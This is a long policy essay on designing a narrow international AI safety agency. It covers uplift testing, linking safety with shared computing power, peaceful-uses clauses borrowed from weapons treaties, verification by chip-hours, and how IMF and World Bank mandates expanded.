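Article 19 binds states that have joined the Covenant, and an international agency cannot join. A member state that blocked the essay on the agency's instructions could still violate its own obligations. It could not satisfy the legality test by citing the example charter, because "all measures necessary" does not specify which answers are forbidden. The test would also not apply equally to all members, since the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but China, which signed it in 1998, has not ratified it.

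### Can a rule on technical help stay narrow?

The best reason to think a safety mandate can target catastrophic misuse without controlling speech is that testers can define dangerous help without considering anyone's political views. They measure "uplift", which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. Suppose four of 50 beginners successfully plan a laboratory procedure using an internet search engine, and 19 of another 50 succeed when they also have a chatbot. The success rate rises from 8 to 38 per cent, an uplift of 30 percentage points.

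The joint British and American test was similarly neutral because it measured a model's own technical ability and didn't require anyone to judge whether a political statement was true. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 tried to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

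Testers can also measure persuasion by counting how many people change their minds, but they cannot tell from the count alone whether any harm has occurred. Almost everyone agrees that an engineered pandemic is a harm, whereas voters who change sides may simply have heard a good argument. A rule that required both uplift and a direct route to mass death would cover a virus protocol but not a persuasive essay.

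Even this rule is hard to apply in biology, because the same methods can serve vaccine research and weapons. By 2011 two teams had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details, then changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers. The Dutch government made one of the researchers, Ron Fouchier, apply for an export licence before he published. Both papers came out in full, but Dutch officials had used a rule meant to stop the spread of weapons to decide whether a scientist could publish.

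Filters would create a similar problem on a much larger scale. Suppose people ask a chatbot ten million biology questions a day, and 100 of those questions come from people planning an attack. A filter blocks 95 of the 100, but it also blocks 0.1 per cent of the harmless questions, or about 10,000. More than 99 per cent of the blocked questions would come from students, doctors and other people with no harmful plans. Developers could give verified laboratories wider access, but someone would have to decide which laboratories qualified.

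Political pressure is the other serious difficulty. Sunak's institute initially had misinformation in its remit but lost it fifteen months later under a different government. CAISI began scoring political answers soon after its founders denounced censorship. A precise definition of uplift could not stop ministers from giving an institute another task. In an international agency, though, a government that wanted to block the essay would need other members to accept a new definition or practice, and some of them might agree with the essay.

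## How treaty bargaining adds economic tasks to a safety agency

Governments can also widen an agency's mandate before the agency exists. A treaty needs enough states to join, and some will want something in return. Negotiators can combine separate subjects in one deal so that each party gains enough to agree, which political scientists call issue linkage. If poorer countries accept limits on frontier AI only in exchange for computing power, the new agency may have to distribute chips as well as inspect them. The founders would have written this economic task into its charter, so nobody would need to reinterpret the charter later.

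### When another subject helps an agreement

The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett explained in 1979 how linkage can benefit everyone. It works best when each subject on its own would benefit one side and hurt the other. The table applies this to two possible AI treaties, using invented numbers for what each group expects to gain or lose compared with having no treaty.

| Treaty | Leading AI states | Other states |
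|---|---|---|
| Safety rules only | +5 | −1 |
| Shared computing power only | −2 | +4 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 |

The leading states would reject a treaty that only distributed the means to build AI, and the other states would reject one that only restricted AI. Both groups would sign a treaty that combined the two, so the agency it created would have to distribute the means to build AI as well as restrict it.

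The example assumes that the other states expect a net loss from safety rules. A catastrophe would hurt them too, but under the rules they would have to admit inspectors and give up the chance to build their own frontier models. If they valued protection from a catastrophe 2 points more, they would gain 1 point from the safety treaty and would sign it without receiving any chips.

The leading states could also offer cash instead of chips. If they paid the others 2 points to sign the safety treaty, the results would be +3 and +1. Tollison and Willett treated linkage as a substitute for such payments, which governments often find hard to defend at home.

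James Sebenius, who had worked on the American side of the law of the sea talks, showed in 1983 that adding a subject to a negotiation can also destroy an agreement. If the leading states thought they would lose 6 points rather than 2 from sharing chips, the combined treaty would leave them 1 point worse off and they would refuse it.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also combined navigation rights, which the United States wanted, with an international authority for mining the deep seabed. The authority could limit production, run its own mining company and make private miners share technology. The United States refused to sign because of the mining rules. In 1994 governments dropped the production limits and the technology-sharing requirement. Most industrial countries other than the United States then joined.

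In 1980, the political scientist Ernst Haas described three ways negotiators link subjects. In tactical linkage, they connect subjects only for bargaining advantage. In substantive linkage, they share an understanding that the subjects affect each other. In a middle case, states share a general goal but are unsure how the subjects fit together.

A substantive link could expand an AI agency's work more than a tactical one. If members added chip-sharing only to win votes, the agency's lawyers would have little reason to extend that task. But if members agreed that unequal access to AI was a cause of catastrophe, almost any policy against inequality could count as safety work.

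### How patents entered the World Trade Organization

Intellectual property became part of world trade law through linkage. The main trade treaty before 1995, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, dealt mostly with barriers to trade in goods. When a new round of talks began in Uruguay in 1986, the United States wanted to add patents and copyright. India and Brazil led the opposition and argued that these subjects belonged in the World Intellectual Property Organization.

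The negotiators settled on the phrase "trade-related aspects of intellectual property rights, including trade in counterfeit goods", which could have meant little more than stopping fake watches at the border. By 1994 it covered a set of minimum standards for national law, including a requirement that patents on medicines last at least 20 years.

In return, richer countries promised to phase out their textile quotas and reduce protection for their farmers. Governments had to accept nearly the whole package to join the new World Trade Organization (WTO). But the exchange was not entirely voluntary, because the United States had also used threats. In 1988 it put tariffs on some Brazilian goods because Brazil did not grant patents on medicines. A developing country may therefore have signed to avoid tariffs like these, which could have hurt it more than the agreement would.

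The benefits also came late. Importing countries had ten years to remove their textile quotas and could leave about half of the trade until the deadline in January 2005. India had already lost a WTO case in 1997 over how it handled applications for drug patents.

Linkage also let members punish a violation in one area by withdrawing benefits in another. In 2000 the WTO allowed Ecuador to suspend some protection of European intellectual property because the European Union had broken the rules on banana imports, though Ecuador never did so. An AI agency with both safety and economic tasks could have a similar option, such as cutting off a country's computing power for turning away inspectors.

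### What Davis found in agricultural talks

Christina Davis (2004) studied US farm trade negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999. She found that governments were more likely to open their farm markets when the talks formally tied agriculture to other sectors. She argues that this linkage changes who lobbies. Farmers fight a deal on farm goods alone, and few others care. If the deal also covers cars and electronics, manufacturers have a reason to oppose the farmers. In 1993 Japan, which had kept out almost all foreign rice, agreed to admit imports equal to 4 per cent of its consumption, rising to 8 per cent.

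The next round of trade talks, which began in 2001, shows the risk of this all-or-nothing approach. The talks broke down in 2008, largely over how far developing countries could raise farm tariffs when imports surged, and that dispute held up agreements on many other subjects.

Davis's explanation would apply to AI only if a powerful group in the leading states gained from adding the subject to the negotiations. Chip makers might, because they could sell processors for a shared pool. AI developers would be less enthusiastic if the pool's users became competitors. Her evidence also comes from rich trading partners with long experience of bargaining over tariffs, so it is a weak guide to a first treaty between states that barely agree on what the danger is.

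### What different people asked for at Bridgetown

On November 23, 2026, the United Nations and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. She probably meant the initiative in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Norway and Finland launched in September. The summit also issued its own Call to Action, and Xinhua summarized its main request.

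| Source of the request | Addressed to | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian and Finnish call | Companies | Test models before deployment and let independent evaluators examine them |
| Norwegian and Finnish call | Governments and regional organizations | Coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation |
| Norwegian and Finnish call | UN members | Explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds |
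| Bridgetown participants | Governments, businesses and philanthropies | Provide basic computing power through regional pools |
| Bridgetown Call to Action | Governments, the private sector, financial institutions and foundations | Invest more in AI capacity in the Global South |

These requests are not yet issue linkage, because nobody offered to accept controls in exchange for chips. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported beforehand that the organizers had not planned a negotiated outcome. The UN's technology envoy described the Secretary-General's proposed risk framework as neither a treaty nor regulation. The investors in the Call to Action could also be separate from the institution in the Norwegian and Finnish call. A development bank, for example, could pay for processors without having any say over frontier models.

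Still, governments already present AI oversight and access to AI's benefits together. In their call, Norway and Finland promise stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". A cap on training could widen that gap by preserving the leading countries' advantage, so the promise gives other states a reason to ask for compensation. Finland's transport and communications ministry described the summit's main message as well-governed AI with more evenly shared benefits, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

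Two leaders at Bridgetown proposed conditions for selling AI. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a set of AI safety commitments, to get access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That would link safety to trade by threatening to exclude companies that refuse. Mottley wanted the buyer's right to shut off a model in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale".

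Some of the requested investment would fund safety work. Global Issues cites a World Bank report that counts 500 computer security incident response teams in high-income countries and only six in low-income countries. allAfrica notes that many models are also less safe in languages such as Caribbean creoles, and local researchers are well placed to test them. Haas would probably have called this connection to safety a substantive link. Shared processors for crop forecasts may be just as valuable, but they have much less to do with preventing a catastrophe.

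The Elders, a group of former world leaders, have called for AI safety to be "broadened to include its social, political, and economic impact". Under that definition, sharing chips would already be part of safety, so negotiators would not need to bring it in as a separate issue linked to safety.

### Who gets the chips

A promise to share computing power leaves open how to divide it. Suppose an agency runs a regional pool of 10,000 processors for three countries. An island has 1 million people and 50 researchers ready to use the processors, a technology centre has 19 million people and 1,500 such researchers, and a large, poor country has 80 million people and 450.

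| Country | Equal shares | Shares by population | Shares by number of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island | 3,333 | 100 | 250 |
| Technology centre | 3,333 | 1,900 | 7,500 |
| Large, poor country | 3,333 | 8,000 | 2,250 |

Dividing the pool and deciding who uses it first are matters of economic policy. Each country does best under a different rule for dividing the pool, and safety testers have no special knowledge of which rule is fair. After the division, someone must also decide whether a hospital, a weather service or a start-up goes first.

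The agency would need to set some conditions on access, and it could reasonably forbid users to train a frontier model and require them to keep records. But once a country's hospitals and tax office relied on the pool, a threat to suspend access could frighten its government more than a fine. Members might then follow the agency's advice on content or employment even if the charter gave it no power to issue orders on either. Unlike Mottley's shut-off right, which would protect a country from a dangerous supplier, the power to suspend access would let the supplier put pressure on the country.

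The United States has already tried to allocate chips for security reasons without a treaty. A rule issued by the Biden administration in January 2025 let eighteen close allies buy advanced AI chips freely. Most other countries faced limits, which they could raise by making security commitments. Poland was not among the eighteen, although it belonged to both NATO and the European Union. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. An international agency in which Poland had a vote might have served it better than the rule did, even if the agency had broad economic powers.

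A pool could also become large enough to need inspection. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, as Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* records. At about $31,000 for an H100 chip, the fund could buy about 96,000 chips if it spent nothing on buildings, electricity or other costs. Running together for 30 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would perform about 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold for a frontier model. Regional pools would divide up the chips, but an agency that ran several pools would be inspecting its own equipment.

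The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear reactors and regulated their safety, and critics argued that promotion weakened regulation. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the two tasks to separate bodies.

Even without sharing between countries, a safety rule can determine who gets computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its chips among customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. A regulator limits how much service customers may lose and how long new capabilities may be delayed. In one case, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. Those figures depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research works, which nobody can measure well. But a regulator that adopted such a rule would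 still be deciding how much AI service accountants and hospitals could buy.

### Whether states would sign a narrow treaty

The best argument for combining safety and economic tasks is that states may never agree to create an agency limited to safety. States that are behind in AI have little reason to accept limits that would keep them behind. China and India stayed out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay for poorer ones to switch to alternatives. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also offered states access to civilian nuclear technology in return for forgoing nuclear weapons.

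Developing countries have also gained more influence over the AI agenda. The AI summits began in 2023 with Britain's AI Safety Summit. The 2026 summit was in India, the first host in the Global South, where the theme was AI's impact and organizers wanted to spread AI's benefits, according to the South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). Guterres told that summit that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" (UN India, 2026). In July he named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities for AI governance, according to IISD.

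But a first treaty on frontier AI may not need all these countries. It needs the states whose companies can train the most dangerous models and the few that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them. If Barbados refused to sign, the limits on American and Chinese developers could still work. The case for linkage is stronger if training gets cheaper and more countries can build dangerous models, or if the founders want the agency to have worldwide legitimacy from the start.

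Leading states may not want the safety treaty either. In New Delhi, the American delegation warned against centralized control of generative AI, according to The Korea Times (2026). If the United States valued a safety treaty at −1 instead of +5, adding shared chips would lower its total payoff to −3. Linking the two issues therefore fails if the states expected to benefit from the safety treaty don't want it.

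### Separate funds and treaties

Governments could provide benefits without giving the safety agency an economic task. The Montreal Protocol's fund is a useful model because it pays only the extra cost of complying with the treaty. Developed and developing countries hold equal numbers of seats on its executive committee, and existing bodies such as the World Bank carry out the projects. A similar AI fund could pay for incident response teams and local testing, and a development bank could run any pools of processors.

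Countries can also bargain over access in climate talks. COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* describes inclusive access to computing capacity, data, finance and skills as essential if all countries are to use AI for climate action. But the pledge is voluntary and creates no new obligations, so it is a poor substitute for a binding promise to supply chips.

The main weakness of separating the two treaties is that donors can stop paying once developing countries have accepted inspections, which would return the result in the example to +5 and −1. Negotiators could make the treaties take effect on the same day, require donors to pay several years' contributions in advance, and let recipients suspend some duties if payments stopped. These terms would preserve the exchange without making inspectors choose between a hospital and a start-up.

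The link could still give the safety agency some economic power. Donors would probably want proof of a country's compliance before the fund paid, and they might ask the agency to provide it. The agency's role would be fairly narrow if it certified only whether inspectors had been allowed into declared data centres. But if the fund asked it to certify "responsible use of AI", a country could lose its processors because of what its chatbots told voters.

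## Treaty clauses that guarantee peaceful uses

Founders who want an agency to leave ordinary uses of AI alone could write that limit into its treaty. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons each contain a peaceful-uses clause, which protects the use of a controlled technology for permitted purposes. In the nuclear case, related wording has helped limit inspectors to nuclear matters. But governments still disagree about which uses count as peaceful, and promises to help with peaceful uses can give an agency a second task.

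### What the three clauses require

Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, begins, "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right" of every party "to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". The wording implies that states already had this right, and it stops anyone from using the treaty to take it away. States must exercise the right in conformity with Articles I and II, which ban spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons.

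A second paragraph adds a duty to cooperate. Parties must facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those that can must help develop peaceful applications further. The paragraph sets no amounts, so Kenya could not use it to demand a particular reactor from Canada. But Canada would find it hard to justify refusing all nuclear cooperation with a member that kept the rules.

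The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further. *Article XI Economic and Technological Development*, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives members an express right to develop, produce, trade and use chemicals, subject to the rest of the Convention. Members may not keep restrictions on peaceful chemical trade among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations, or use the Convention "as grounds for applying any measures other than those provided for" or permitted in it. The last rule comes close to a ban on mandate expansion, although it binds the member states and not their organization.

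Peaceful work with biological agents is legal under the Biological Weapons Convention because the Convention's main ban does not cover it. Article X contains no general right to use these agents. UNODA's *Assistance and Cooperation under the Biological Weapons Convention* describes the article's call for the "fullest possible exchange".

| Clause | Right to use the technology | Duty to cooperate |
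|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, Article IV | Preserves an existing right | Yes |
| Chemical, Article XI | States the right expressly | Yes, with limits on trade restrictions |
| Biological, Article X | None | Yes |

All three treaties also require members to avoid hampering economic or technological development. This requirement governs how members and inspectors carry out each treaty. It does not create a right to the technology or a duty to share it.

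### How the nuclear clause works with inspection

States without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, which are IAEA checks on their nuclear material. Other parties may sell them nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, only if the material is under safeguards. A country that wants nuclear trade therefore has a reason to admit inspectors.

*Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (NPT Briefing Book, 2026) contains the model for these agreements. Paragraphs 1 and 2 limit safeguards to the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that nobody diverts material to nuclear explosives. Paragraph 4 requires inspectors to avoid hampering a state's development or causing "undue interference" in its peaceful activities. Paragraph 8 allows the IAEA to require only the minimum information it needs. The agreement gives inspectors no authority to act if they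 learn that a reactor is losing money or underpaying its staff.

Iraq exposed the weakness of this system. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret enrichment programme, some of it in other buildings on the same site.

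The IAEA then separated the measures it could take under existing agreements from those that needed new consent. For the second group, its board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997, which each state could accept or decline.

| Measure | Did it need the Additional Protocol? |
|---|---|
| Special inspections at undeclared places, a power the board reaffirmed in 1992 | No |
| Design information as soon as a government decides to build a plant, instead of about 180 days before nuclear material arrives | No |
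| Environmental samples, such as dust, from places inspectors already visited | No |
| Reports on fuel-cycle research without nuclear material and on the manufacture of centrifuge parts | Yes |
| Access to any building on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice | Yes |
| Environmental samples from other locations | Yes |

The IAEA's board could reaffirm special inspections because paragraph 2 of the model agreement covers "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities, which the agency understood to include material a state had hidden. But in 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the treaty.

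More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force, while Argentina, Brazil and Egypt declined to do so. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

The IAEA's powers grew considerably after Iraq, but its inspectors still looked only for nuclear weapons work. This is fairly good evidence that an "exclusive purpose" clause can keep inspectors to one subject. It is weaker evidence that such a clause limits their powers, because the IAEA's own board decided which measures needed new consent and no court reviewed the decision.

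### Iran and the right to enrich uranium

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons typically need about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level. Enriching natural uranium to 3.67 per cent takes more than half the work of reaching 90 per cent, so even a low cap leaves a country much closer to a weapon than it was before enriching.

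Iran built an enrichment plant in secret, which an opposition group revealed in 2002. From 2006 the Security Council ordered it to suspend enrichment. Iran cited Article IV, but members' obligations under the UN Charter override those under other treaties, so the clause could not exempt it from the Council's orders. In a 2015 deal with major powers, Iran accepted a temporary cap on enrichment of 3.67 per cent. The United States left the deal in 2018. In September 2025 European governments used a procedure in the deal to bring the Council's earlier demands back into force, although Iran, Russia and China dispute that this was valid.

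Governments still disagree about what the treaty permits. At the Doha Forum in December 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres described a right to enrich up to "three point something percent". Iran's mission in Vienna replied that peaceful enrichment had no limit, citing 20 percent for radioisotopes and higher levels for naval propulsion. Dominican Republic Post's *Iran refutes UN chief’s claim that NPT caps enrichment* (2026) explains that the treaty contains no percentage. Analysts think Guterres may have had the 2015 cap in mind. The United States, at war with Iran since February, wants Iran to give up enrichment entirely. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens*, Guterres suggested that Iran could reopen the Strait of Hormuz if the United States accepted civilian enrichment in return.

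Iran is right about the missing number, but Article IV protects enrichment only if it conforms with the ban on acquiring weapons, and inspectors cannot currently check whether it does. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that Iran had not let inspectors into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Its stock of highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for, and the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran has also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan but has not let the IAEA inspect it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The strikes gave Iran a reason to distrust inspection, but without inspection it cannot easily show that its programme is peaceful.

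### Export-control groups

Promises of exchange have also failed to stop suppliers from restricting trade. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The treaty itself used similar language. Article V promises members the benefits of "peaceful applications of nuclear explosions", such as digging canals, though no government ever supplied such an explosion under it. Exporting countries responded to India's test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on conditions for nuclear sales.

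The Australia Group does the same for chemicals, biological agents and related equipment. Governments formed it in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, and it has about forty members. Iran and other developing countries have argued that its controls violate Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention and Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention. Members answer that both conventions also forbid helping anyone make weapons, and that they meet this duty through export licences.

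Both sides can point to treaty text, and no court has settled the dispute. In 1992 the Australia Group's members promised to review their controls, aiming to remove them for states that fully complied with the new Chemical Weapons Convention, but they largely kept the controls. India, once a critic, joined the group in 2018.

An AI treaty would probably lead to a similar dispute over chips. A state that accepted inspections but still could not buy chips would cite the treaty's peaceful-uses clause, and the exporting state would cite its duty to prevent catastrophes.

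### How a promise of help creates a second task

Before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, the IAEA already had the task, under its 1956 Statute, to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity. The treaty's promise of exchange gave members another reason to support this work, which includes the plant breeding and health projects that Liu found in the agency's job postings. The OPCW, which enforces the chemical weapons ban, calls upholding the ban while promoting peaceful chemistry "a very delicate balancing-act".

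The two tasks can interfere with each other. In 2007, to carry out Security Council sanctions, the IAEA's board suspended 22 of 55 technical aid projects involving Iran. An AI agency that ran a pool of processors could suspend access in the same way.

If an AI treaty promised "the fullest possible exchange" of AI and made the safety agency responsible for it, the agency would soon be arranging chip supplies, training courses and perhaps access to models. This would involve it in ordinary AI use, which the clause was meant to prevent. Founders could instead put the duty on governments alone, as in the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no agency comparable to the IAEA. But poorer members of that convention have complained for decades that richer ones do too little.

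### A draft clause for AI

The following invented clause borrows from all these texts and could go into the example charter:

> 1. Nothing in this Treaty affects the right to develop, use and trade AI for any purpose not listed in the Annex.
> 2. The Agency shall inspect only to verify that nobody is using AI for a purpose listed in the Annex, and shall request only the information this requires.
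> 3. Neither the Agency nor any party may cite this Treaty as grounds for restricting other uses.
> 4. Parties shall help one another to obtain AI for peaceful purposes. The Agency shall not distribute this help.

The Annex would list making weapons capable of mass killing, attacking essential services such as hospitals and power grids, and training systems that nobody can control.

Paragraph 3 would stop the agency from ordering chatbots to refuse political persuasion unless members added persuasion to the Annex. It would also protect the accounting assistant. A government could still restrict either one under its own laws, but it could not cite the treaty as the reason. Paragraph 2 would be harder to apply, because inspectors would need to know what people were using AI for.

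Nuclear inspectors can often detect diversion by measuring how much material a plant has. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium and ships out 40 under seal. It should have 60 left. If inspectors find only 51, then 9 kilograms are missing, and the IAEA treats 8 as roughly enough for a bomb.

An inspector can't detect the misuse of an AI model by counting equipment, because nothing goes missing. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, normally used its software to find drugs and screen out toxic molecules. In an experiment described in a warning it published in 2022, its scientists reversed the setting so that the software favoured toxicity. In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The company could have returned to medical research the same afternoon with all its computers still in place.

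Inspectors could account for computing time instead. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its records accounted for only 500,000, inspectors could ask whether the rest had gone into a secret training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would begin with checks on whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. It includes the hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually allow more safe uses with fewer inspections. But counting chip-hours might not distinguish a search for antibiotics from a search for nerve agents, because both could take the same number.

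### Defining "peaceful" by use, user or capability

The table applies three possible definitions to invented cases.

| Case | By use | By user | By capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital seeks antibiotics with a model that could also design nerve agents | Peaceful | Peaceful | Not peaceful |
| An army runs its payroll on a weak chatbot | Peaceful | Not peaceful | Peaceful |
| A hospital chemist secretly asks the first model for a nerve agent | Not peaceful | Peaceful | Not peaceful |

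The definition by use is the fairest, and the only one that gives a sensible answer in all three cases. It also resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention, which permits toxic chemicals for legitimate purposes if their types and quantities fit those purposes. A factory that needs 50 kilograms of an ingredient but orders 5 tonnes has to explain the excess. With AI, a single answer may be enough to cause harm, so the amount of use is much weaker evidence of its purpose. The definition by use could therefore lead to the most intrusive monitoring, because to catch the hospital chemist, the agency might have to read what everyone at the hospital types, or require the developer to do so.

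Defining peaceful use by who the user is avoids the need to read people's questions, but someone must decide who can be trusted. It also fails to protect against insiders. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

Testers can measure a model's capability before anyone misuses the model. But if a treaty defined peaceful use by capability, a hospital whose model was too capable would lose a useful medical tool, and the rule would affect more hospitals and companies each year as capable models became cheaper to build.

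The draft clause would probably work best if it let the agency inspect models based on their capability but prohibited them based on their use. Inspectors would have no reason to examine the army's payroll chatbot, and the hospital could keep its model if it accepted some controls. Paragraph 6 of the model agreement in the NPT Briefing Book already requires something similar of nuclear inspectors, who must concentrate on the stages of production involving material that could readily be made into a weapon. The clause would also need a published test of capability and a way to appeal the testers' decisions.

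The superintelligence agreement offers some of the same protection. Its drafters want to preserve access to current, safe AI applications and suggest that access to AI infrastructure "for allowed use" could persuade more states to join. But inspectors would check that large groups of chips were used only for acceptable purposes. Under the invented clause, every purpose would be acceptable unless the Annex listed it, so a company with a new use for AI would not have to wait for the agency's approval.

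## Charter wording that has limited expansion, and wording that has not

A clause that sounds strict may do little to limit an agency. The World Bank's charter forbids the Bank to consider politics, yet its staff now work on corruption, courts and criminal justice. A single member can block any amendment to the chemical weapons treaty, but in 2018 the other members gave its inspectors a disputed new task by an ordinary vote. It therefore makes sense to judge each kind of clause by what happened after governments adopted it. Most of the cases selected here involved a public dispute that left a record, so they can show how a clause holds or fails but not how often. If a clause discouraged officials from even proposing a new task, there would be hardly any record of it.

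### The World Bank's ban on politics

Article IV, Section 10 of the World Bank's charter forbids the Bank and its officers from interfering in a member's political affairs or being influenced by the member's political character. It adds that "only economic considerations shall be relevant to their decisions".

For decades, World Bank staff treated corruption as a political subject. Then in 1989 a Bank report blamed many of Africa's economic problems on a "crisis of governance", and staff needed to know whether they could work on governance. Ibrahim Shihata, the general counsel, advised in 1990 that the Bank could do so where governance clearly affected the economy. It could help a government reform its civil service or its accounts, for example, but not favour a party or a form of government.

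James Wolfensohn, the Bank's president, went further in 1996 and publicly promised to fight "the cancer of corruption". He later recalled that the Bank's lawyers had warned him not to use the word "corruption" because it was political, so he decided to treat corruption as an economic and social problem.

He had a good argument. If officials steal $20 million from a $100 million road loan, the country gets $80 million worth of road but must repay $100 million. But most political questions also affect the economy, so the distinction no longer excluded much. In 2012 a later general counsel cleared work on criminal justice, which the Bank had long avoided. In 2023 the Bank stopped new public lending to Uganda over a harsh law against homosexuality, which it said contradicted its values. It resumed lending in 2025 with extra safeguards against discrimination in its projects.

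The ban still has some effect. The Bank does not make loans conditional on free elections, and staff have to find an economic reason to take up a sensitive subject. An AI agency told to consider "only safety" would probably develop the same way, because staff who wanted to study political persuasion could call it a safety problem.

### The IMF's "macro-critical" test

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble and regularly reviews its members' economies. Its staff traditionally cover subjects such as exchange rates and government budgets. They may cover another subject if it is "macro-critical", meaning that it significantly affects a country's economic stability or its balance of payments (the record of its transactions with the rest of the world).

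An internal IMF review warned in 2014 that using this test alone "could imply a massive expansion of the Fund's advice", according to *Enhancing Clarity of Principles for Engagement*. The IMF therefore added a test of expertise in 2015. Staff had to give advice on a macro-critical subject if the IMF had expertise in it, and otherwise they were to analyse it with help from other organizations.

Between 2018 and 2022 the IMF's board nevertheless approved strategies on governance, social spending, digital money, climate change and gender. It approved the digital money strategy even though the subject did not yet count as macro-critical. The governance and climate strategies implied that staff should give advice whether or not the IMF had the expertise.

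*The Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate* (2024), a review by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, found that the Fund's legal mandate had not changed since 1978 and that the IMF had never decided that any of the newer subjects was no longer macro-critical. In a survey for the review, 31 per cent of staff did not agree that their colleagues shared an understanding of how to judge whether a subject was macro-critical. A former IMF leader told Liu that the mandate had stayed the same while "what has been defined as macro-critical" kept changing.

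Most members thought the new subjects were relevant, so staff had not simply escaped the members' control. But most of the board's directors felt that the managing director and a few powerful members had largely chosen those subjects.

In April 2025 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent demanded that the IMF and the World Bank return to their core mandates and complained that the IMF spent "disproportionate time and resources" on climate change, gender and social issues, according to Axios' *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank* (2025). The Biden administration had also told the IMF to leave climate expertise to others. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Bessent thought the IMF was "making progress at getting back to basics" and welcomed the World Bank's decision to drop its climate finance targets.

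In *The IMF and Climate Change* (2026), the evaluation office describes the macro-critical test as "challenging to use as a filter". It warns that the IMF may now cut its climate work too far. Members with about a third of the IMF's quotas, which largely determine votes, want less of this work, while most governments want at least as much as before. The IMF's climate work grew under this test and then, with the test unchanged, came under pressure to shrink because powerful members' priorities had changed.

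"Core mandate" can be interpreted as broadly as "macro-critical". In the October statement, Bessent also praised the World Bank's plans for minerals, including deep-sea mining, and announced an American contribution to a fund for nuclear energy.

### Denying an organization authority

Some treaties list what an organization may not do. Under Article 22, paragraph 2, of the WHO Pandemic Agreement (2025), the Agreement gives the WHO's staff and Director-General no authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies, or to require measures such as travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns.

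Nobody has tested this clause, because the Agreement is not in force. WHO members adopted it on May 20, 2025, but countries cannot sign it until members also adopt an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. Members missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex. In November they were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The Agreement then needs sixty ratifications to take effect.

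The clause would make it very hard for WHO lawyers to argue that the Agreement implies a power to order a lockdown. But it covers only powers that come from this Agreement, and it restricts the WHO's staff but not the Conference of the Parties, where governments will vote. The Conference may give the staff "such other functions" as it decides. The WHO could still recommend a lockdown, and a government that wanted one could cite the recommendation.

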